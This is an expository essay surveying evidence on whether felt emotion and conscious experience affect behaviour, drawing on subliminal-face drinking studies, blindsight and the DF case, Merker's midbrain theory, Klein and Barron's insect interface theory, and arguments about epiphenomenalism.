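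| Thirst | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Average | 23 ml | 27 ml | 32 ml |
| Low | 34 ml | 26 ml | 17 ml |

The difference was statistically significant only among very thirsty people, who also poured more than twice as much after happy faces as after angry ones (79 ml and 37 ml). Yet their estimated mood, on a scale from −5 to 5, was lower after happy faces (1.70) than after angry ones (2.34), though not significantly. In a later test, people picked out the hidden faces correctly 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

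In a second experiment, 29 students took one sip of the drink, said how much they would pay for a can and rated their mood on 20 items, such as "excited" and "irritable". Those who said what they would pay before rating their mood offered 37 cents after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. Again, their mood ratings did not change.

One strength of these experiments is that the researchers asked about feelings within minutes of showing the faces, rather than relying on memory at the end. But the order of the questions causes a problem. People who rated their mood first would pay about the same after either kind of face (33 and 34 cents), and Winkielman and colleagues infer that the effect on price fades quickly. If so, any faint feeling might also have faded before the people whose valuations had changed rated their mood. No group in the second experiment showed both an effect on price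 and an unchanged mood straight after the faces.

The samples were also small, with about 13 people seeing each kind of face in the first experiment. The effect on drinking appeared only when the researchers took thirst into account, and a second round with the opposite expressions had no effect. In the second experiment, people made 16 guesses each and identified 54% of the hidden faces, about 1.7 standard errors above chance, so some of them may have glimpsed something.

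Even if nobody saw the faces, the students might have felt something about the drink rather than about themselves, a possibility Zhang and Winkielman now consider. The faces may have made the drink seem more or less appealing, much as parents see charm as a quality of their baby rather than a warm feeling of their own. Asking about mood would not reveal this. But if the drink had seemed nicer, people should have called it more delicious, and they didn't in either experiment. The hidden faces changed how much people drank, wanted and would pay, which fits Berridge's "wanting" better than unconscious "liking".

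### Did later work find the same?

*Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, a later study also led by Winkielman, again found that people consumed more after happy faces than after angry ones, and more after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones. Emotional words tended to have the opposite effect. Whether the faces were subliminal or visible made no significant difference. This supports the claim that faces influence drinking, but it comes from the same researcher, and Zhang and Winkielman accept that strong claims about unconscious perception and unconscious affect need careful checks and replication.

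Other researchers doubt that people react emotionally to pictures they have not seen at all. *Affective processing requires awareness*, published in 2015 by Mikko Lähteenmäki and colleagues, reports five experiments with 178 people. Participants saw masked pictures for different lengths of time and, after every trial, rated how clearly they had seen the picture on a four-point scale. When they reported seeing nothing, they could not tell pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones, and the pictures did not affect their next responses. When they had even a partial impression, they could tell the two kinds apart, and the pictures did affect their next responses. People were also quicker to say what kind of thing was in a picture than whether it was pleasant, which is surprising if the brain evaluates a picture before recognising what it shows.

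Part of the conflict may arise because Lähteenmäki and colleagues measured quick judgements about single pictures, while Winkielman and colleagues measured drinking after eight hidden faces in a row, so a small effect could have built up. But Lähteenmäki's group also checked awareness on every trial, which many earlier studies did not. For example, in *Women's Greater Ability to Perceive Happy Facial Emotion Automatically*, masked happy faces made people judge neutral faces more favourably, but people were only asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything. In 2016 Nicholas Hedger and colleagues pooled studies of 2,696 people to see whether people prioritise threatening pictures they are not aware of seeing. Fearful faces gave the most consistent results, but the overall evidence was weak because of poor awareness tests and simple visual differences between the pictures.

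Studies of people with blindsight avoid some of these problems. Brain damage keeps these people from seeing the picture, so the experimenter can show it for as long as necessary. Some of them can guess above chance whether a face in their blind area is happy or afraid. In 2009 Marco Tamietto and colleagues reported that two such patients smiled slightly at happy faces and bodies they could not see, and frowned slightly at fearful ones. Their pupils also widened more at the fearful ones, and their facial muscles responded faster than they did to pictures the patients could see.

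This is good evidence that people can respond emotionally without seeing what caused the response. But the patients may have felt a little uneasy without knowing why. Paul and colleagues point out that few studies of unseen emotional pictures ask about such feelings, so the mood ratings in the drinking experiment are unusually valuable despite their limits.

Winkielman and Berridge (2004) also argue in *Unconscious emotion* that the systems behind basic positive and negative reactions evolved before those behind awareness, so the reactions must once have worked without awareness. This is plausible if awareness depends on newer parts of the brain. Panksepp would deny that it does, because he located feeling in the old systems themselves.

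### Mood as a running summary

A mood lasts longer than the reaction to a smile and often has no particular object. One explanation is that it summarises how things have been going. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues had 26 people choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were. They described the answers with the formula

happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ.

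Here t is the current round and j runs over all the rounds so far. CR is the sure amount, if the person took it. EV is the average amount a chosen gamble would pay, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the person got minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each of these matters, and w₀ is the person's usual level of happiness. The number γ is between 0 and 1, so older rounds count for less.

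Suppose w₂ is 1, w₃ is 2 and γ is 0.7. Someone wins £6 on a gamble with a 50% chance of paying £6 and otherwise nothing. The expected value is 3 and the error is 3, so the win adds 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 to her happiness. If the chance had been 90%, the same £6 would have added only 5.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 6.6. The 9 shrinks to 6.3 after one round and to 4.4 after two.

The formula predicted people's answers well and also worked for more than 18,000 people who played a similar game on their phones. Happiness depended on recent expectations and surprises, not on people's total winnings.

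Eran Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues have argued that an animal could use a summary like this to judge whether its surroundings are getting better or worse. If several fruit trees have more fruit than the animal expected, it is probably spring, and the animal should expect more from the trees it has not yet visited. But the formula describes how happy people say they are, and a brain could keep the same total and use it to adjust its expectations without the person feeling happy.

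Judgement-bias tests look for this kind of adjustment in animals. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl trained rats to press a lever for food after one tone, and to leave it alone after another tone to avoid an unpleasant noise. Some of the rats then lived in cages where small things kept going wrong, such as damp bedding. When these rats heard tones between the two, they pressed more slowly and less often than the other rats, as if they expected the noise. Researchers have since found similar "pessimism" in dogs and starlings, although Paul and colleagues note that some studies found no effect or the opposite one.

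Honeybees also seem to have lower expectations after a bad experience. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues shook bees for a minute, as a badger raiding the hive might, and then offered them smells between one that had signalled sugar and one that had signalled something bitter. The shaken bees were less likely than unshaken bees to put out their mouthparts. The test measures expectations, so it cannot show whether bees feel anything. If they don't, this effect of low mood doesn't require feeling, and if they do, low mood may be much more widespread than people think.

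### A blink and a longer wince

An experiment that weakened a feeling without hiding its cause would be more informative. *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (Kauvar, Richman and colleagues, 2025) describes one that came close to this, using the machine with which opticians blow air at the eye. Each person received 40 puffs in groups of eight, and each puff lasted about 60 milliseconds. People blinked at once, then kept the eye partly closed for some time after the puff ended, and they described the puffs as unpleasant.

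Four healthy volunteers had the puffs on one day while receiving ketamine and on another while receiving salt water. At the doses used, ketamine makes people feel detached from themselves and their surroundings. The drug left the quick blink intact but reduced the longer closing of the eye. The volunteers still noticed the puffs but mostly stopped describing them as unpleasant, and those whose eye responses changed most reported the greatest change in how the puffs felt.

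Mice responded in much the same way. Their eyes closed further over a series of eight puffs, and for a while afterwards they were less interested in rewards, so the effect went beyond the eye. Ketamine stopped this gradual closing but not the blinks. Kauvar and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the brains of both species. After a puff, activity spread quickly through much of the brain, and a slower pattern followed. Ketamine mainly shortened the slower pattern.

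They explain the build-up with a model in which the activity decays at a steady rate. If a puff adds 1 unit, the amount left after s seconds is

e^(−s/τ),

where τ (tau) says how long the activity lasts. As an invented example, suppose that the puffs come every five seconds and τ is 10 seconds. About 61% of the activity remains when the next puff arrives, and after eight puffs the total is about 2.5 units. If ketamine cuts τ to 2 seconds, only 8% remains each time, and the total never rises above about 1.1, although each puff has the same immediate effect as before. Rutledge's γ does the same job in the model of happiness, by setting how long each event goes on counting.

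Ketamine is closer than most drugs to the imaginary one that removes only the unpleasantness of a burn, because people on ketamine still noticed the puffs and blinked at them. The results fit two views equally well. One is that the longer response needs feeling and the quick reflex doesn't. The other is that lasting brain activity causes both the unpleasantness and the half-closed eye, and that ketamine removes both by shortening that activity. Ketamine also shortened mice's response to a neutral tone, so it did not act only on emotion.

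The human evidence is thin as well. All four volunteers had taken ketamine before and could probably tell which day they were getting it, which might have influenced what they said. Kauvar and colleagues recorded from the brains of patients with epilepsy and analysed seven of the 14 who had the standard infusions. They chose these seven partly because ketamine had reduced their longer eye closure, so the recordings can show what happens in the brain during this effect but not how common the effect is. They did not test whether people given ketamine would later be as keen as others to avoid the puffs.

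### Setting a feeling aside

The best evidence that felt emotion affects choices comes from people who discount their feelings. Zhang and Winkielman describe an experiment in which people read an annoying story, wrote about a similar event in their own lives, and then received offers to split $10. Many rejected an unfair offer of $1, even though rejecting it left them with nothing. People rejected fewer offers if the experimenters had warned them that their anger came from the earlier task and should not affect their decisions. In an older study by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people reported less satisfaction with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones, but not if they had first attributed their mood to the weather.

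These people seem to have treated the feeling as information about the offer or their lives, and ignored it once they knew where it came from. If anger had worked only by bringing hostile thoughts to mind, the warning should not have made much difference. But a warning might also make people more careful in general. Paul and colleagues also mention a recent debate about how reliable the weather effect is. In an earlier experiment by Winkielman and colleagues, hidden faces still influenced people who had been given another explanation for their feelings, as one would expect if the faces had produced no feeling to explain away.

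A feeling can also be present without affecting behaviour. Galit Shaham and Hillel Aviezer repeatedly showed people pictures of happy and angry body postures, and asked them to frown whenever the background was a certain colour. People frowned faster when the posture was angry, and this continued throughout the experiment, although the happy postures gave them less and less pleasure. If the feelings had caused the difference in speed, it should have shrunk as the pleasure faded. But frowning at a colour takes a fraction of a second, so the result may not apply to slower choices, such as rejecting an unfair offer, where people have time to consider how they feel.

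So far, the evidence for unfelt emotion is best for quick or simple effects, such as a faster heartbeat, a grimace at a bitter taste or a slight frown. The case that feeling matters is stronger for slower decisions that depend on many considerations. Paul and colleagues suggest a possible reason, based on the theory that consciousness makes information available throughout the brain. On this theory, unconscious mechanisms could run the more stereotyped parts of an emotion, while the conscious part helps coordinate the rest and adapt it to new situations. A frightened hiker might freeze without feeling her fear, but need to feel it to ask whether the shape ahead is really a bear.

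This would give conscious emotion a function, though perhaps not because of how it feels. Someone needs to know that she is angry, and why, to set her anger aside. She usually knows because she feels it, but an accurate, unfelt signal that she was angry because of the story might let her make the same correction.

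## Does locating objects in space require experience?

When a person turns from the sink to the stove, the image of the kitchen sweeps across the back of her eyes, but the kitchen seems to stand still. Her brain somehow attributes the shift in the image to her own movement. Does an animal have to experience its surroundings to find its way around them?

### Telling one's own movement from the world's

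If an image slides to the left across the eye, either the object has moved left or the eye has turned right, and the image alone can't show which. The brain can often tell by using a copy of the command it sent to the muscles. If we count movements to the right as positive, then

change in object's direction = change in image position + change in gaze.

Suppose she turns her eyes 10° to the right and the image of the stove shifts 10° to the left. Adding the two gives −10 + 10 = 0, so the stove has stayed where it was. If the image of a cat shifts only 6° to the left, the sum is −6 + 10 = 4, so the cat has moved 4° to the right. When she presses gently on the side of one eyelid, the eye moves without the usual command, so the brain adds nothing to the image's shift and the room seems to jump.

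The senses also measure direction from different places. Ears are fixed to the head, but eyes turn in it. If a kettle is 20° to the right of her nose and her eyes are turned 15° to the right, the kettle is 5° to the right of the centre of her gaze. Her brain has to add the 15° back before it can match the sight of the kettle to its whistle. It has to convert the direction again to reach for the handle, because her arm starts from her shoulder.

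A model of space centred on the body deals with both problems. It records where things are in relation to the body, whichever sense detected them, and updates these positions when the body moves. This explains why a mobile animal would benefit from such a model, but not yet why the animal would experience anything.

### A body inside a world

In *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), Björn Merker pointed out that people are conscious of a stable world in which to act, but not of the calculations that correct for their own movement, or of the thousands of muscle movements they use to get what they want. He inferred that consciousness arose to help mobile animals decide what to do.

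Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, explained how experience might help. An animal has to decide which need is most urgent, which object to go for and what movement to make, and each decision depends on the others. For example, an antelope slightly more hungry than thirsty might still do better to drink first if it is already running towards a stream. An animal that made each decision separately would miss this. Merker proposed that the brain brings all three together in a model of a body moving through a world, where the animal's needs influence what the body does next.

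He thought the basic version of this model was in the roof of the midbrain, part of the upper brainstem. This region includes the superior colliculus, which helps turn the eyes and head towards things. The colliculus contains maps of what the animal sees, hears and touches, stacked in layers so that signals from the same direction can meet. Signals about possible actions arrive in the middle layers. Just below the colliculus is an area involved in defence, aggression and responses to pain, which could supply information about needs.

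In Merker's view, people experience the world as they do because they are conscious of this model. They seem to look out from a single point behind the bridge of the nose, although they have two eyes. He thinks this point is the origin of the model's coordinates, and that people never see the point itself because the model locates everything else in relation to it.

Feelings represent needs in the model. Merker's example is breathing, which people seldom notice while the gases in their blood are at normal levels. If carbon dioxide builds up, they suddenly feel they are suffocating. By then, breathing automatically may not be enough, and they may have to remove something from the throat or climb out of a pit full of gas. Merker suggests that the need becomes conscious because it now affects where to go and what to do.

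This is a good account of when it would be useful to bring a need into the model. But a robot vacuum cleaner can also keep a map of a room and its own place in it, correct the map as it moves, and head for its charger when its battery is low. Merker holds that a model with the right structure *constitutes* conscious experience. Someone who rejects this could accept everything he says about the midbrain and still think the model works unconsciously.

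Merker (2013), in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, later proposed that the full model is in the dorsal pulvinar, an area between the colliculus and the cortex. To argue that such a small structure could hold everything a person is aware of at once, he calculated that about 164,000 picture elements could reproduce a person's whole view through one eye in black and white, as sharply as the person sees it. From this he estimated that a few million neurons could represent what all the senses present to consciousness, and the pulvinar has enough.

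### Without most of the cortex

If experience depends on the upper brainstem, it might survive the loss of the cortex. Merker begins with evidence that the effects of damage to the cortex can be misleading. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual areas of the cortex on one side of cats' brains. The cats stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of their view, as if blind there. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, they began turning towards moving things in that half again, though they still could not tell one pattern from another. The first operation had apparently upset the balance between the two colliculi, and the second partly restored it. So the cats' blindness after the first operation did not show that they needed those areas of cortex to locate things.

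Rats can do much more than this without any cortex. They climb, swim, groom and defend themselves, and females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise young. Cats that lost theirs in infancy find their way around by sight and touch, and can learn to use what they see to choose which way to turn in a maze.

Merker's human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth, often after a stroke in the womb. He joined an internet group for their families, read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 that described what the children did. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old, and Science News reported that they had been born without roughly 80% of their brains.

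The children turned towards sounds and sometimes towards things they saw. They preferred certain toys, tunes and people, and a familiar adult could play with a child in a way that built from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or pressed switches to start a favourite toy, and seemed pleased when it worked.

Most of these children have some cortex left, which might explain what they can do. Merker argues against this explanation because the children usually hear better than they see, even though the auditory cortex rarely survives and some of the visual cortex often does. This is a good reason to think that the brainstem makes them turn towards sounds. It is less clear what produces their preferences and games, since he observed only a few children and relied heavily on messages from parents, who may see more in a child's behaviour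 than a stranger would.

The children cannot say whether they experience anything. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* describes a six-year-old boy who regularly turned his head and eyes towards sounds although he had no cerebral hemispheres. Merker would count this as a sign of consciousness, but the paper presents it as an example of unconscious hearing, on the assumption that experience requires the hemispheres. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes checking whether such children have the two kinds of sleep that go with more and less dreaming in other people. Finding both would be some evidence of experience, though the brainstem might produce the same cycle in someone who never dreamed.

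Most researchers who look for the basis of consciousness in the human brain disagree with Merker. Paul and colleagues say that others more often think the upper brainstem makes experience possible without producing it. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain keeps people awake but thinks phenomenal consciousness needs the cortex and the thalamus. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* objects that Merker relies on how rats and children move. Another difficulty is Merker's own observation that monkeys without a superior colliculus still look at things, though with less variety and without being easily distracted. Merker compares the colliculus to a commander whose army can fight on without him. That may explain the monkeys' behaviour, but it makes it hard to find out whether the colliculus produced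 experience.

### From senses to values in an insect

Insects have no midbrain, but they face the same problems of movement, and the wind can easily blow them off course. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, argue that insects and vertebrates solve these problems in a similar way and that the solution gives rise to experience. An "interface" here is a process that converts different kinds of information into a form in which they can be combined.

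A bee that needs nectar and pollen first has to distinguish her own movement from movement around her. The central complex, a group of structures in the middle of an insect's brain, handles much of this. It can cancel out the change in view that a turn should produce, and it can keep track of a heading for a while after the insect loses sight of its landmark.

The bee's brain must also bring her different senses and possible movements into one frame, so that "the yellow flower" and "turn left" refer to the same space. This frame need not be a picture or a ready-made map. Klein and Barron think each animal largely learns a frame that suits its own body. They draw on the mathematician Henri Poincaré's argument that an animal's ability to compensate for changes by moving is enough to define a space with a centre. The bee then represents the world "from here", without needing any idea of herself.

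The bee also has to take into account what her body needs and what she has learned about different flowers. The mushroom bodies, another pair of structures in the insect brain, store much of this learning, and chemical signals adjust how much it affects behavior. For example, hungry fruit flies approach smells they associate with food, but well-fed ones ignore them.

The interface uses all this to estimate how good each possible action would be. A Q-value, as in Q-learning, is the value of an action in a given situation, including rewards that come later. A *multi-objective* Q-value keeps a separate number for each goal. Suppose the bee can fly to one of three patches:

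| Patch | Expected nectar | Expected pollen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 8 |

Patch A has a Q-value of (8, 0), B has (3, 3) and C has (0, 8). If the colony is short of pollen, C is best. But if it urgently needs at least a little of both, the bee should go to B, and no weighted sum of the two numbers could tell her to. Let n be the weight for nectar and p the weight for pollen, both positive. B beats A only if

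3n + 3p > 8n, so 3p > 5n,

and B beats C only if 3n > 5p. These can't both be true, because p would have to be larger than n and n larger than p. A rule that compares the *smaller* number for each patch does choose B, since 3 is more than 0.

This is one reason Klein and Barron doubt that a brain simply adds everything up in a common currency, the single scale on which Cabanac thought animals compare pleasures. But the rule that chooses B still gives each patch one score, so the example counts against adding but not against every common scale.

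A separate process then has to choose between the actions. Klein and Barron leave this step out of the interface because animals may use different rules for it. In an insect, the central complex and mushroom bodies work with the lateral accessory lobes to produce a steering command. The result of the action changes what the insect expects next time. Klein and Barron emphasise that the steps up to the Q-values depend on one another. The bee can't work out the value of a flower without knowing how to reach it, or how to reach it without correcting for her own movement, so the interface has to solve these problems together.

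Its output has some of the structure of experience: a point of view, a difference between the animal and everything else, and a world in which things matter to the animal. Klein and Barron assume, but do not try to prove, that activity in structures of this sort is enough for experience, and they try to describe what those structures do. They compare themselves to the biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some traits are inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carried heredity.

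The comparison with Morgan is less favourable than they suggest, because he could breed flies and count which traits were inherited together, whereas nobody can count a bee's experiences. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes an earlier version of their argument as an analogy. According to Merker's theory, the midbrain is enough for consciousness in vertebrates, and the central complex seems to have the same function in insects. That argument depends on Merker's theory, which most researchers reject.

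Klein and Barron also deny that every system with the same abilities is conscious. They doubt that slime moulds, room-cleaning robots or current reinforcement-learning programs have an interface of the right kind, even if we can describe what they do in similar terms. The nematode worm is probably excluded too, because its drives mostly inhibit one another without entering a common frame. So even if the theory is correct, locating things and choosing between them does not in general require experience, which comes at most with the way animals like bees do it.

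### Helen and the man in the corridor

People and monkeys with blindsight provide a more direct test of whether animals like us need visual experience to locate things. In 1965 Lawrence Weiskrantz removed almost all the primary visual cortex from a monkey called Helen. At first she seemed blind. Nicholas Humphrey, then a student in the laboratory, noticed that she sometimes followed his movements, and he spent much of the next seven years encouraging her to use her eyes. He took her for walks in the countryside on a lead. Eventually she could run around a room full of obstacles and pick up currants from the floor, although she still seemed unable to recognise things by sight. When frightened, she bumped into things as if she were in the dark.

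Humphrey came to think that Helen could perceive objects without having visual sensations. But she could not say what she experienced, so in 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig devised a test of whether other monkeys saw the lights they could locate. These monkeys had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain, yet they almost always touched the right place when a light appeared on their blind side. The experimenters also taught them to press a separate panel when there was no light, and the monkeys then pressed it when a light appeared on their blind side. They behaved as if they could locate a light they had not seen, though a monkey might also class a very strange or faint impression as "no light".

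Human patients can say that they saw nothing. Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed lights in the part of the visual field where a man known as DB said he was blind, in what *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes as possibly the first study of blindsight. When they asked him to look where he guessed each light had been, his eye movements matched its position only weakly, but the match was very clear when he pointed with a finger, especially for larger lights.

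In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported a more striking case, a doctor known as TN whose primary visual cortex had been destroyed on both sides by two strokes. He was blind in everyday life and walked with a stick. The researchers asked him to walk down a corridor without it and did not tell him that they had put boxes and other objects in his way. He steered around all of them, and afterwards he did not know that he had done anything but walk. This was only one walk, and echoes from the obstacles might in principle have helped him. But the result agrees with Helen's behaviour and with tests in which other patients reached for objects they denied seeing.

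According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the detour is more interesting than correct guesses because nobody told TN to avoid anything. However, someone did tell him to walk down the corridor. People with blindsight rarely use visual information from their blind field to start an action on their own. The psychologist Anthony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in his blind field, although he might grasp it if an experimenter asked him to guess where it was. TN could not have planned a route past the boxes or told someone else where they were.

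So perhaps experience allows people to use an object's location for their own purposes. In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that experience evolved to keep how things look separate from what an animal believes about them. For example, two lines can look unequal even to someone who has measured them and found them the same. Their inequality still seems like a fact about the world, whether or not the person accepts it. Someone with blindsight has information about the glass but no such impression, which could explain why he doesn't act on that information until an experimenter gives him a reason to guess.

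However, Helen did go and get currants without being asked. She may have had some visual experience, or years of practice may have taught her to trust guesses that human patients ignore. Patients have also lost more than experience, because without the primary visual cortex, much less information about shape and detail reaches the rest of the brain. The thirsty man may fail to reach for the glass because he doesn't experience it, or because the remaining signals are enough to guide his hand but not to identify a glass of water.

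### Is blindsight just very poor sight?

All this assumes that people with blindsight consciously see nothing. In *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision* (2021), Ian Phillips argued that they see a little, but in a way so unlike ordinary sight that they are reluctant to call it seeing and use a very cautious criterion for reporting that they saw something.

There is good evidence that what patients report about their experience depends on how they are asked. Some patients report that they were aware of something happening, such as a movement, without seeing it. *The nature of blindsight* mentions patients who did better when experimenters asked them to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked to report "seeing" one. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, first found the usual pattern of blindsight in a patient known as GR. In a third experiment,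 they used a graded scale for her experience and concluded that her vision was conscious but severely degraded. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, also found that different ways of asking a patient about her experience led to different conclusions about her vision.

A man known as GY presents Phillips with a harder case. Paul Azzopardi and Cowey found that he was better at saying which of two periods had contained a pattern than at saying yes or no to one period at a time. Caution alone can't explain this, because the measure of sensitivity, d′, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Phillips replies that GY's criterion may also be unstable. If it varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, measured in the same units as d′, then the sensitivity researchers measure with yes-or-no questions is

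measured d′ = true d′ ÷ √(1 + s²).

If his true d′ is 1.5 and s is 2, they would measure only about 0.67. Choosing between two periods avoids this problem because he can compare his two impressions without using a criterion.

In their reply, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that this could explain some findings, and that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. But they argue that Phillips's account cannot easily explain all the main findings together. They also argue that a change in criterion can affect more than what a person is willing to say. The brain may apply a criterion before a signal produces an experience, and damage could make that criterion stricter. A patient would then deny seeing the light because he did not experience it, even though statisticians would describe his answers as cautious.

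Michel and Lau's main point is that awareness can be much worse than we would expect from a patient's accuracy. When researchers made a picture on GY's good side so hard to see that he did no better with it than with one on his blind side, he still reported being aware of it more often. This result is compatible with a small amount of awareness in blindsight. But if experience explained all of his accuracy, we would expect his reports for the two sides to be more similar when his accuracy was equal, unless he described the two kinds of experience differently.

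*From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* gives further reasons to think blindsight is not merely weak normal vision. For certain stimuli, one patient did better on the blind side than on the good one. In another test, researchers asked GY to name the place where a pattern had *not* appeared, and he did worse on his blind side when the pattern had more contrast. The stronger signal seems to have biased his answer towards the true place without helping him follow the instruction. That result is hard to explain if he was using a faint conscious impression. Phillips could say that very strange conscious vision might also be hard to control, but he would then give up one of the usual reasons for calling it conscious.

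Some patients with blindsight have surviving patches of primary visual cortex, while others have none that works, so the same answer may not apply to all of them. There is good evidence that people can locate things with much less visual experience than they would normally have, but weaker evidence that they can do so with none.

### Posting a card through a slot

A woman known as DF suffered brain damage from carbon monoxide in 1988. She could still see colours and textures but could not recognise objects by their shape. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her a slot that could be set at different angles. She could not describe its angle or hold up a card to match it. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned the card correctly as her hand moved forward. She also opened her fingers by the right amount to pick up blocks whose widths she could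 not judge.

Goodale and Milner explain this by distinguishing vision for perception from vision for action. One route through the cortex runs down towards the temporal lobes and helps people recognise things and think about them. Another runs up to the parietal lobes and guides movements. DF's damage was mainly to the first. People with damage to the second may recognise a cup but reach for it in the wrong place. Goodale and Milner think only the first route produces conscious vision.

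If they are right, people can locate an edge precisely enough to act on it without experiencing its position. But when DF had to wait two seconds after a block disappeared from view before reaching for it, she no longer opened her fingers by the right amount, though people with normal sight still did. Touch may also have helped her. Thomas Schenk found that her grip stopped matching the block's width when she had nothing to feel at the end of the movement. Goodale and colleagues reply that people move differently when they know they are grasping nothing.

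It is also uncertain whether DF lacked experience of the slot. Unlike TN, she was not blind, and she saw the slot's surroundings while she posted the card. She might have had an experience of the slot that could guide her hand but that she could not describe or show by holding up the card. Even so, it would be hard to argue that most people's clear experience of shape and angle guides their hands. That experience may matter more before the movement, when they decide what to pick up, and afterwards, when they remember where they put it.

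### Location without pleasure or pain

None of this evidence suggests that pleasure or pain helps in locating things. A creature whose experiences were all neutral could have all the spatial experience described so far. Fitch and colleagues distinguish consciousness of the outside world from consciousness of signals from inside the body. Even if an animal had to experience a predator's position to locate it, the animal might not have to feel afraid.

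Pain often has a location too, but people with pain asymbolia can say where an injury is without minding it. Locating an injury is therefore a separate task from making the animal care about it.

Merker would object to separating them so completely, and so would Klein and Barron. In both theories, the animal's needs are part of the model from the start, because the model exists to help it act. Klein and Barron say that the interface makes things attractive or aversive as well as locating them. If they are right, neutral experience may have come later in evolution, or sights that people think of as neutral may carry a faint valence. But the model could work with needs that were only numbers, as it does in the example with the three patches.

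We can't learn from blindsight whether needs must be felt to play this role, because blindsight removes conscious sight but leaves needs unchanged. The man who does not reach for the water still feels thirsty. A more useful case would be the opposite one, of someone who saw the glass clearly and whose body needed water, but who felt no thirst. If she drank without having reasoned that she should, an unfelt need would have combined with a visible object to guide her action.

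## Could feelings be a by-product that does nothing?

We can describe a mechanism for each of the five roles without mentioning feeling. A circuit in the spinal cord bends the arm, a prediction error changes the value of an action, two signals meet in a single neuron of a worm, and a model of space cancels the movement of the eyes. If mechanisms like these produce all the effects we attribute to feelings, then feelings may do nothing.

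One argument that feelings do nothing is that other systems could do the same work without them. A robot can learn to avoid a stove, but that tells us little about why people avoid it. A more serious argument concerns people's own brains. When a cook who once burned herself checks the dial, nerve cells move her hand, and other nerve cells activate those. If every step has a sufficient physical cause, a feeling separate from the physical steps has nothing left to cause.

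### A steam whistle and a heavy coat

In 1874, Thomas Huxley accepted the view that brain processes cause experiences but experiences cause nothing themselves, which is now known as epiphenomenalism. He compared consciousness to the whistle on a steam engine, which runs on steam but does not help drive the engine. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, explains that physiologists like Huxley were trying to extend the mechanical explanation of reflexes to voluntary action. William James complained that their view made consciousness "a simple passenger in the voyage of life".

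Many people find epiphenomenalism absurd because it seems obvious that pain makes them pull away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the epiphenomenalist's reply that it is never obvious what causes what. In an animated cartoon, a hammer seems to flatten a foot, but the drawing of the hammer does nothing to the drawing of the foot.

Epiphenomenalism also seems to make it hard to explain how people know what they feel. If the painfulness of a burn has no effects, it does not cause the cook to believe that her hand hurts, or to say so. Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, defends a reply by the philosopher William Robinson, which is roughly that the same brain activity causes both the pain and the belief, so the belief is still a reliable sign of the pain. An epiphenomenalist can therefore use people's reports as evidence of what they feel. But people would say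 the same things if the brain activity had never caused any pain, so reports alone can't show that it does.

In biology, a by-product can still have effects. The term means only that natural selection did not favour the trait for those effects. James thought that seasickness and the love of music were by-products of the way the nervous system works, yet both affect behaviour, as when a seasick person goes to bed or a music lover goes to a concert. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson gave the example of a polar bear's coat. Selection favoured a thick coat because it is warm. The coat's weight is a by-product, and it slows the bear down.

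Evidence that pain now helps people learn would therefore refute epiphenomenalism, but not the claim that pain is a by-product in this weaker sense.

### Why do burns hurt?

James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), observed that most things that harm people feel bad and most things that help them feel good. Hunger, suffocation, burns and exhaustion are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Natural selection could explain this if feelings affect behaviour. An animal that enjoyed suffocating, and so kept its head under water, would die within minutes. But if feelings have no effects, an animal could enjoy suffocating and still come up for air, so selection would not remove the enjoyment. It would then be a remarkable coincidence that burns are painful and breathing is not.

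Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which are roughly these:

1. Beneficial things mostly feel pleasant, and harmful things mostly feel unpleasant.
2. If these feelings had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain this pattern.
3. If they do affect behaviour, natural selection can explain it.
4. So the hypothesis that they affect behaviour is better than the hypothesis that they do not.

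Exceptions such as the pleasure of getting drunk only slightly weaken the argument, which relies only on a general pattern. The second and third steps are more doubtful.

### One law or many?

An epiphenomenalist can reject the second step by saying that selection shaped the brain and that fixed laws link brain states to feelings. Suppose animals evolved a brain process that makes them avoid whatever triggers it, and a law of nature makes this process feel unpleasant. Burns, hunger and suffocation would then all feel unpleasant because they trigger this process, even though the unpleasantness itself has no effects.

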